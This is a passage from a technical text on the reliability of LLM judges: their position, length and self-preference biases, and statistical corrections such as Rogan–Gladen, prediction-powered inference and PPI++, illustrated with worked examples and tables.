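Averaging over both orders can still understate a judge's sensitivity to quality. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 98% of the time when the two answers are equally good. A small difference in quality will rarely change its verdict in either order, so the average stays close to a draw. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates that a bias of this size cuts the judge's measured sensitivity from 1 to 0.08, even when the positions are balanced. On real comparisons, the sensitivity measured for Llama-4-Scout by averaging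 was 54% of the value obtained by modelling the position effect explicitly.

### Pairs with a known quality gap

The positive control for both of these tests is a set of pairs with a known better answer. Usami and colleagues wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and answers that met between none and all of them. When the better answer met one more requirement than the other, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 61% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 94%. When it met five more, both models always chose it. The strict rubric eliminated Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences between equally good answers, but also reduced how often it chose the better answer when the difference was one requirement, from 94% to 50%.

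A similar trade-off appeared on the 102 RewardBench 2 questions. Each judge compared the chosen answer with a rejected one of similar length, in both orders. A judge succeeded only when it picked the chosen answer.

| Judge | Rubric | Right | Tie | Wrong | Unreadable | Success rate | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 | 0.588 | 0.539 |
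| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 | 0.873 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.745 |

Usami and colleagues required a lower limit of at least 0.75. Both judges met this requirement with the neutral rubric and missed it with the strict one, though Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only 0.005. (One results table in the paper appears to swap the two rubrics, but the abstract, text and verdict counts all agree with the figures above.) No one could have predicted this difference between the rubrics from the identical-answer test, because all four combinations of judge and rubric had perfect scores on it.

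Whether the strict rubric is worse in practice depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. For Qwen2.5-32B, the strict rubric replaced 19 wrong choices and many right ones with ties. If an unreadable verdict is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict rubric is better whenever a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. For Qwen3.6-35B, it increased both ties and wrong choices, so it is worse even if ties do no harm. Two other judges met the 0.75 requirement with both rubrics on the same questions.

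A judge can also do well on average but poorly in one category. In a larger test on 485 unused questions, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B showed no false preferences between identical answers and passed the utility requirement with both rubrics. With the strict rubric, it picked the chosen answer in 773 of 970 comparisons, or 80%. But in the category that tests whether an answer follows precise instructions, it picked the chosen answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons, or 38%, compared with 88% in the other categories. If half the comparisons came from that category, the same judge would score about 63%. The 38% includes ties as failures, so it doesn't mean that the judge usually preferred the worse answer.

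These success rates also depend on the dataset's labels. To avoid that, Usami and colleagues built 96 small programming problems and ran every program on every permitted input. Three judges rated every pair of equivalent programs as a tie and met the requirement for choosing correct programs over faulty ones. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, had 2 false preferences on RewardBench 2, so passing these tests on simple code is not enough to show that a judge is reliable on other material.

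### Repeated runs and panels

Running a judge again on identical input measures its random error, which is also the baseline for the order test. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model comparing statements for political science studies picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests. Reversing the order of the statements changed 8.5 to 8.8% of verdicts, far more than the 1.4% that changed on repetition.

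A judge can be highly repeatable without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.289.

For the same reason, a majority vote over repeated runs helps little. If the errors of K votes have correlation ρ, the votes provide roughly as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes. Yang and colleagues estimated correlations of at least 0.94 for Qwen3 judges, so five votes provide little more information than one. Five votes raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

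Different models on a panel also share errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority verdicts of panels with 5 to 17 judges were wrong on 19 to 37% of items across five benchmarks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Checking whether judges agree or reversing the presentation order would not expose a bias like that.

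Contradictions are more informative than agreement, because they prove something is wrong. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that the scores Llama-3.1-70B gave to single answers conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts in 23% of cases. Some of these conflicts arise because a five-point scale gives the same score to answers of different quality.

### Length

Length bias is harder to measure than position bias because longer answers are often better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The physicians' own review of the answers is unfinished, so nobody knows how much of that advantage reflects better quality. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found correlations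 below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges, though they tested only one rubric and warn against generalising.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing length and content independently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares each answer with a version padded with filler, and a complete answer with a shortened one. A judge that responds only to length prefers the longer version both times, while one that responds to quality prefers the unpadded answer in the first comparison and the complete answer in the second. On a scale where positive values mean a preference for padding, Llama scored +0.44 and Claude −0.12, and both usually preferred the complete answer to the shortened one.

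Weaker judges tend to be more susceptible to length bias, a preference for longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers fifteen judges and reports strong length bias in cheap models and none in the most advanced ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some newer reward models, which score answers during training, instead penalise length. An evaluator who subtracts a standard length bonus from every judge's scores would make such a model's scores less accurate.

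### Self-preference

A judge that ranks its own model's answers first may be biased, or the answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separate the two by comparing how different judges rank the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges did not see who had written each answer. Revealing the names reduced the effect by 0.09 places, so the judges were probably responding to a shared style or idea of quality, not to the author's name.

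A judge's rate of choosing its own answers would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Qwen3.5-122B placed its own answers above only 30% of their competitors, yet it ranked them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. The rank measure also has a limit, because no answer can rank above first. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its self-preference of 0.97 is nearly the largest possible, and comparing it directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94 would be unfair.

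Studies with stricter controls find less self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers 39% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it voted for the substitutes. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance with this control. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared after the analysis adjusted for answer quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good answers from bad.

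These findings are compatible. The substitution test isolates a judge's extra preference for its own answer, beyond the effect of its uncertainty on hard questions. Both matter when ranking models, since either can raise a model's rank. The 1.22-place figure measures their combined effect, but only relative to other judges, which have their own biases.

### Severity and consistency

Judges that give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts need a richer description than two error rates. Item response models, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can provide one. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model in which an answer of quality x gets a score of k or more with probability

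P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x − b_k))).

The threshold b_k is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring at least k, so a severe judge has high thresholds. The slope a, called discrimination, determines how reliably the judge's scores reflect quality. An answer half a unit above the threshold has a 62% chance of scoring at least k if a = 1 and an 82% chance if a = 3. To test consistency, Choi and colleagues add typos, line breaks or synonyms to the rubric and fit separate thresholds and slopes for each version.

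Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fit a related model to the scores 17 judges gave to 1,600 news summaries, with a separate severity for each judge. They also measured how hard cases were to judge by how far the scores departed from the model's predictions after it accounted for quality and severity. Between the larger judges and human experts, estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but estimates of difficulty at only 0.09. Sending human reviewers only the cases where the judges' scores look erratic would therefore miss many that people find hard.

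These models cannot establish accuracy on their own, because they infer quality from the judges' scores. If every judge overrates confident answers, the model will overestimate the quality of those answers, and no judge will look too lenient. Ba and colleagues say that quality in their version means the panel's consensus, not correctness.

The reliability figures from such models need similar care because they depend on how much the answers vary in quality. Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge. They calculate reliability as the variance in estimated quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation error. With an error variance of 0.25, reliability is 0.80 for a set of answers whose quality has a variance of 1, but 0.50 for a more uniform set with a variance of 0.25.

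Zhu demonstrates the problem using KR-20, an older coefficient that measures how strongly scores on checklist items correlate across answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

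## Correcting a judged score for one model

Once an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, some simple algebra turns its reading into an estimate of the true rate. The expected reading is p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, the correction from disease screening.

Suppose a judge passes 620 of a model's 1,000 answers. People have also labelled 100 other answers correct and 100 wrong. The judge passes 90 of the correct ones and rejects 80 of the wrong ones, so q1 = 0.90, q0 = 0.80 and J = 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.60.

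### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The estimate depends on three measured shares, p, q0 and q1, and each has its own sampling error. A small error in p moves the corrected rate by 1/J times as much. An error in q0 moves it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and an error in q1 by θ/J times as much in the opposite direction. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its share and adding up the results gives the approximate variance:

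Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, m1 is the number of labelled answers that are correct, and m0 is the number that are wrong. Edwards and colleagues credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen's original paper.

In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000236, 0.000256 and 0.000324. Dividing their sum by J² gives 0.00166, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.041. The 95% interval is therefore 0.60 ± 0.08, or 0.52 to 0.68. The usual interval around the raw score, 0.59 to 0.65, is much narrower because it leaves out the judge's errors. About 70% of the variance of the corrected rate comes from the 200 labels, so even judging an unlimited number of answers would only narrow the interval to between 0.53 and 0.67.

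The formula fails when the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled answers, because it then treats the error rate as exactly zero. This would happen with Kaplan's medical classifier, which had no false positives in 200 answers. Lee and colleagues use an adjustment, published by Lang and Reiczigel in 2014, that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labelled answers. With this adjustment, the specificity of Kaplan's classifier would be 201/202, or 0.995. In the worked example, the adjustment makes almost no difference, and the interval is still 0.52 to 0.68.

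Flor, Weiß and colleagues tested such intervals on about a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020). The older intervals, most of which treat the error rates as known exactly, contained the true value far less often than the intended 95%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one both came close to 95%.

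### What happens with a weak judge

Now suppose that q1 = 0.60 and q0 = 0.55, so J is only 0.15. If this judge also passes 62% of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.55 − 1)/0.15 = 1.13, which is impossible. A judge that passes 60% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones should pass between 45% and 60% of any model's answers. A pass rate outside that range can mean that the error rates do not apply to these answers, as Edwards and colleagues note. But chance alone could explain this result, because an estimate of q1 from 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.05.

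Evaluators commonly report 1 when the corrected score is above 1 and 0 when it is negative. The Bayesian method that Flor and colleagues tested avoids these impossible values because it considers only rates between 0 and 1, but neither approach supplies information missing from the judge's verdicts.

The weak judge's reading is no more useful when it is plausible. If the true rate is 0.60, the judge's expected reading is 0.54, which the formula correctly turns back into 0.60. But the standard error is 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to above 1. Fiedler found a real case when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The estimate of J was 0.09, its interval included zero, and the intervals for Gemma's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

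### Are the labels better on their own?

An evaluator could also skip the judge, have people label 200 of the tested model's answers drawn at random, and report the share that are correct. If the true rate is 0.60, this estimate has a standard error of √(0.24/200) = 0.035. The Rogan–Gladen method has a larger standard error, 0.041, even with the good judge and 1,000 additional answers.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score has a smaller variance than the score from the labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers and a large random sample of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 0.854. At 0.854, the two variances are equal when the true rate is 0.5, and the corrected score has the larger variance at any other rate. At 0.90, the corrected score has the smaller variance for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83.

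None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. A judge can therefore be worth using for one task and not for another.

### Prediction-powered inference

There is a way to start from the labels and still benefit from the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add an adjustable weight, λ. For a judged score, the estimate is

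θ = y + λ(p_all − p_lab),

where y is the share of labelled answers that people marked correct, p_lab is the share of those same answers that the judge passes, and p_all is the share of all the answers that it passes. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method, known as PPI.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and passes 620 of them. People label 200 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and mark 116 correct, so y = 0.58. The judge passes 120 of the 200, or 0.60. Since it passes slightly more answers overall than in the labelled sample, the sample probably contains slightly too few correct answers. PPI adds the whole difference of 0.02 and arrives at 0.60. PPI++ adds only part of it:

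0.58 + 0.713 × (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.594.

With q1 = 0.90, q0 = 0.80 and a true rate of 0.60, 87% of the answers that the judge passes are correct, and so are 16% of those it rejects. The weight is the difference between these two rates, so each extra pass counts as about 0.71 of a correct answer. In general, the best weight is θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)]. This formula applies when p_all includes the labelled answers. If the 200 labelled answers are in addition to the 1,000, the evaluator multiplies the weight by 1,000/1,200, which gives 0.594, and the estimate becomes 0.592.

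Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, however bad the judge is. Because people label a random sample, the judge's pass rate on that sample equals its overall pass rate on average, so the bracket averages zero and the weight affects only the random error.

This is also why PPI++ works with weak judges. Its weight is proportional to J, so an uninformative judge gets a weight of zero and the estimate is the plain average of the labels. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with a weight of 1/J, which grows as the judge gets worse. The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* to 200 randomly drawn labelled answers and 1,000 others graded only by the judge, at a true rate of 0.60.

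| Method | Weight, good judge (J = 0.70) | Standard error | Weight, weak judge (J = 0.15) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 0.041 | 6.67 | 0.255 |
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.048 |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 0.026 | 0.12 | 0.034 |

With the weak judge, a chance difference of one point between the two pass rates moves the Rogan–Gladen estimate by almost seven points. Plain PPI is also worse than the labels alone in this case, a problem PPI++ was designed to fix.

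The ranking of the three corrections holds generally. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach with the same data.

### Why anyone still uses Rogan–Gladen

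The proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the tested model's answers. The 200 labelled answers in the first example are not a random sample, because someone chose to include 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. The share of correct answers is therefore 0.50 by design, and the judge passes 110 of the 200, or 0.55. Putting these figures into PPI++ with the same weight gives 0.50 + 0.713 × (0.62 − 0.55) = 0.55, five percentage points below the true rate.

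The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 0.60. It uses the labels only to find q1 and q0, so the share of correct answers among them has no effect on its average. Ignoring that share makes the estimate less precise when the sample is random but prevents bias when it is not. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the tested model's true accuracy at 0.5 and varied the accuracy in the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

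This protection covers only changes in the share of correct answers. The judge must still have the same q1 and q0 on both sets, which is a much stronger assumption if the labelled answers come from another model.

### How the corrections perform in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.70 at 21 true rates between 0 and 1, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels each time. Over 10,000 repetitions, the adjusted Rogan–Gladen interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every true rate. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

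They then used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate the win rates of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the users' votes served as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors and held back the rest to check the result. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

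*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the methods in simulations of 2,000 answers, of which people label 1, 5 or 10%. The simulated judges have sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased, because dividing by a poorly estimated J shifts the average estimate as well as widening the spread.

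The test on real data used newer models. It matched Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons for each pair. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, both predicted users' votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled, repeated this 1,000 times, and calculated 90% intervals.

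| Method | Share of intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on judge and pair | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the possible range will contain the true win rate, but the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. PPI++ clearly did best, though probably not because of the judges. The standard formula gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 labels alone. PPI++ had an advantage in this test because it gave bad judges little weight.

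### Dividing the labels between correct and wrong answers

An evaluator who uses Rogan–Gladen can choose how many labelled answers of each kind to collect. The variance formula shows why this matters. When most answers are wrong, the term for specificity dominates, so labels on wrong answers reduce the error most. For judges with low error rates, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest when

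m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

In the first example the ratio is 0.87, or about 93 wrong answers to 107 correct ones, so the even split was already close to optimal.

The split matters more for rare behaviours. In the earlier case of a model that does harm in 5% of its answers, this judge's reading is p = 0.235. Splitting 200 labels evenly gives a standard error of 0.058. The rule gives 164 harmless answers and 36 harmful ones, which reduces the standard error to 0.047. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 192 harmless and 8 harmful, with a standard error of 0.044. The rule is less accurate here because it assumes a judge good enough for p to be close to θ.

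Even the best division of the labels is a poor use of them in this case. Labelling a random sample of 200 of the model's answers, without using a judge, gives a standard error of 0.015. With a true rate of 5%, a judge with equal error rates would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction to do better than labels alone.

In practice, evaluators also don't know which answers are correct before labelling them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten correct and ten incorrect answers to estimate rough error rates, then using those rates to divide the remaining labels. Evaluators can draw on an existing dataset with known answers, or keep labelling until they have enough of the rarer kind. They should not use the judge's verdicts to find likely correct answers, because if they label mostly answers the judge marked correct, they will rarely see the correct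 answers it rejected and will overestimate its sensitivity.

### Scores with several levels

Many judges give grades instead of a pass or fail. The two error rates then become a table called a *confusion matrix*, M. Its entry in row a and column b is the probability that the judge gives grade a to an answer whose true grade is b. If t is the list of true shares for each grade and r is the list of shares that the judge reports, then r = M·t on average, and so

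t = M⁻¹·r,

where M⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. With two grades, this reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Lee and colleagues tried the correction on 1,000 simulated conference papers with six possible grades. The simulated judge avoided extreme grades, and the researchers estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled papers. The table shows the average counts over ten runs.

| Grade | True count | Judge's count | Corrected count |
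|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject | 150 | 127 | 150 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 322 | 280 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 312 | 265 |
| Accept | 200 | 157 | 195 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43 | 57 |

The correction removed most of the bias on average, but single runs varied widely. Judging by the reported standard errors, the corrected count of weak rejects typically varied by about 37 papers from run to run, compared with 11 for the judge's own count. The judge overcounted weak rejects by only 22, so correcting its count in a single evaluation would typically increase the error. For weak accepts, which the judge overcounted by 62, the correction was still worthwhile.

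The instability arises partly because a six-grade matrix contains 30 separate error rates instead of two, and a random sample of 200 papers includes only about ten strong rejects from which to estimate five of them. Inverting the matrix then magnifies the errors in these estimates. If the judge gives much the same grades to papers that deserve "accept" and "weak accept", the two columns of the matrix are nearly identical, and the judge's counts give almost no information about how to divide papers between those grades. This is equivalent to a J close to zero. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades, or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones.

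An evaluator who needs only the average score can avoid the inversion. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* recommends calculating the average human score for each grade the judge gives. If people give an average of 3.6 to the answers the judge scores 4, every 4 counts as 3.6. The evaluator averages these converted scores over all the answers, then adds the average of human score minus converted score on the labelled answers. PPI++ is similar but uses a straight line to convert the judge's grades. In simulations with three grades, both methods gave valid confidence intervals, but using a separate average for each grade gave narrower ones when human scores did not rise evenly with the judge's grades.

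### Choosing an estimator

The choice of method depends largely on where the labels come from. If they come from a random sample of the tested model's answers, PPI++ is the best choice for a yes-or-no score. If the share of correct answers in the labeled set differs from the tested model's, whether by design or because someone collected the set earlier, only Rogan–Gladen is suitable, and it requires a good judge. If the judge is weak and there is no random sample, the remedy is to label some of the model's answers.

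Whether the judge is worth running at all depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)],

where m is the number of labelled answers and N is the total number of answers. From simulations, Arawjo recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using one below 0.2. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)]. The good judge has a ρ² of 0.50 at a true rate of 0.60, so 200 labels out of 1,000 answers are worth 333. The weak judge has a ρ² of 0.02, which makes them worth 204. At a true rate of 5%, even the good judge has a ρ² of only 0.13, and the 200 labels are worth 223.

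Evaluators can use the same formula to plan how many labels to buy, which *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers in detail. At a true rate of 0.60, reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes 600 labels without a judge, but only about 310 with the good judge and 10,000 answers in total.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists several conditions for these savings, including that the labelled and unlabelled answers are comparable and that the judge is independent of the labelled data. An evaluator who adjusts the judge's prompt to fix its mistakes on the labelled answers breaks the second condition. The judge will then look more accurate on those answers than on the rest, so Arawjo advises tuning it on a separate set. The choice of weight also becomes unreliable with very few labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels and refuses to report results from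 fewer than 15.

The raw score can be closer to the truth than a corrected one. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one. This happens in the first example in this section, where the true rate is 0.60. The raw score has a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.015, which give a root mean squared error of 0.025. The corrected score has almost no bias, but its root mean squared error is 0.041. PPI++, at 0.026, also does no better than the raw score.

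The raw score does well here because this judge's two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of two thirds. With 100 labels of each kind, the raw score has a smaller total error than Rogan–Gladen only for true rates between about 0.54 and 0.79. At a true rate of 0.50, the raw score's typical error is 0.052, compared with 0.042 after correction. More labels narrow that range.

An evaluator does not know the true rate in advance, and needs q1 and q0 to work out where the errors cancel. The raw score's interval is also misleading inside the favourable range. The usual 95% interval around this judge's raw score contains the true rate about 74% of the time when that rate is 0.60, and about 11% of the time when it is 0.50.

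## Applying one calibration to several models

If correcting one model's score takes 200 labels, correcting ten models' scores separately takes 2,000. An evaluator can use fewer labels by labelling only one model's answers, estimating the judge's q1 and q0 from them, and using these to correct all ten scores. A team that tests a new version of its model every week would then never need another label. Lee and colleagues point out that labelled sets are expensive, so evaluators collect them in advance and keep them fixed while new test data arrive.

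The plan relies on the *constant-error assumption* that the judge passes the same share of every model's correct answers and rejects the same share of every model's wrong ones. The models can still differ in how often they are right. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators use the same judge and the same prompt on both sets of answers. But the answers themselves still differ, and some wrong answers are harder to spot than others.

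Evaluators can share one calibration across several models only with the Rogan–Gladen correction, because PPI++ needs labels on each tested model's own answers. Evaluators who share a calibration must therefore accept Rogan–Gladen's instability when the judge is weak, and Fiedler proves that no other way of sharing avoids it.

### Why error rates differ between models

A judge can treat every model alike and still have different error rates on each. Suppose it rejects 85% of short wrong answers but only 55% of long ones, whichever model wrote them. If one in six of model A's wrong answers is long, the judge's specificity on A is 0.80. If five in six of model B's wrong answers are long, its specificity on B is 0.60.

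A model's style can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error on other models.

A judge's error rates can also depend on how closely it resembles the tested model and how difficult the questions are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. The judge therefore accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge with constant error rates can produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone does not refute the assumption that error rates are the same for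 every model. The shared mistakes are better evidence against that assumption, because models differ in how many they share with a given judge. The paper recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge separately.

A judge's error rates can vary across models for reasons other than a shared model family. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini models answered questions from supplied material that contained a planted false claim, and the same three models judged whether each answer contained an error. The Gemini judge caught 86% of the false claims repeated in GPT's answers, 85% in Grok's and 91% in Gemini's. The other two judges also caught the largest share in Gemini's answers, so a shared family may not explain the Gemini judge's higher rate there. How a model answers seems to matter more. Of 209 apparent false alarms, 176 came from answers that pointed out a conflict or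 declined to answer for lack of information, so a judge will raise more false alarms on a model that often responds in those ways.

### A correction that adds error

Suppose an evaluator measures q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80 on model A and applies them to model B. The judge's sensitivity on B is also 0.90, but its specificity is only 0.60, as in the example with long answers. B is right 60% of the time, so the judge's expected reading is

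0.90 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70.

Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.71, which is further from the true 0.60 than the raw 0.70. Using B's own error rates would have given (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 0.60.

The confidence interval does not reveal the problem. With 1,000 judged answers from B and 100 labels of each kind from A, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.79. More labels on A's answers would only narrow the interval around 0.71.

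Fiedler derives the size of the error for large samples:

error = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J.

Here θ is the tested model's true rate, and J comes from the shared calibration. Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the tested model minus their values in the shared calibration. For model B, the formula gives an error of −0.40 × (−0.20)/0.70 = 0.11. Halving J would double the error for the same Δq1 and Δq0.

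Comparisons between models suffer most. If A is also right 60% of the time, the judge's readings are 0.62 for A and 0.70 for B, a false lead of 8 points for B. When the evaluator corrects both scores with A's error rates, the specificity terms cancel, and the estimated difference is simply

(0.70 − 0.62)/0.70 = 0.11.

Using the same calibration for both models can therefore only enlarge the difference between their raw scores. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, this undoes the shrinkage caused by the judge's errors. But the correction never changes which model is ahead, so if the raw scores favour the wrong model, it makes the false lead larger.

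A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still show a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.50. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each, but it measures rates of 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.60 for both. Dividing the measured difference by J would increase it from 14 percentage points to 23, even though the true difference is zero.

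### Simulated comparisons

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models, A and B, where B was truly 5 points more accurate. On each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity, but its J could be higher on B than on A. Fiedler measured how the methods' bias and interval coverage changed with J and with ΔJ, the difference in J between the models.

In one series, ΔJ stayed at 0.05 while J on model A varied. The raw comparison was biased throughout, though only slightly with the best judges. Intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and more rarely still at low values. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model removed much of the bias but left the estimates highly variable. PPI++ intervals had close to the intended 95% coverage across the whole range of J.

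When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the error formula reduces to ΔJ(θ − 0.5)/J, so the same ΔJ produces a larger error when J is smaller. For a model that is right 75% of the time, a ΔJ of 0.05 produces an error of 1.6 points if J is 0.80 and 4.2 points if J is 0.30. The second error is nearly as large as the difference the simulation was meant to detect.

In the other series, J on model A stayed at 0.30 while ΔJ increased from zero, and the shared correction became steadily more biased. When ΔJ reached 0.30, the shared correction was more biased and had worse coverage than the raw comparison. PPI++ remained comparatively stable because it used labels from both models.

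### A test on exam questions

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels.

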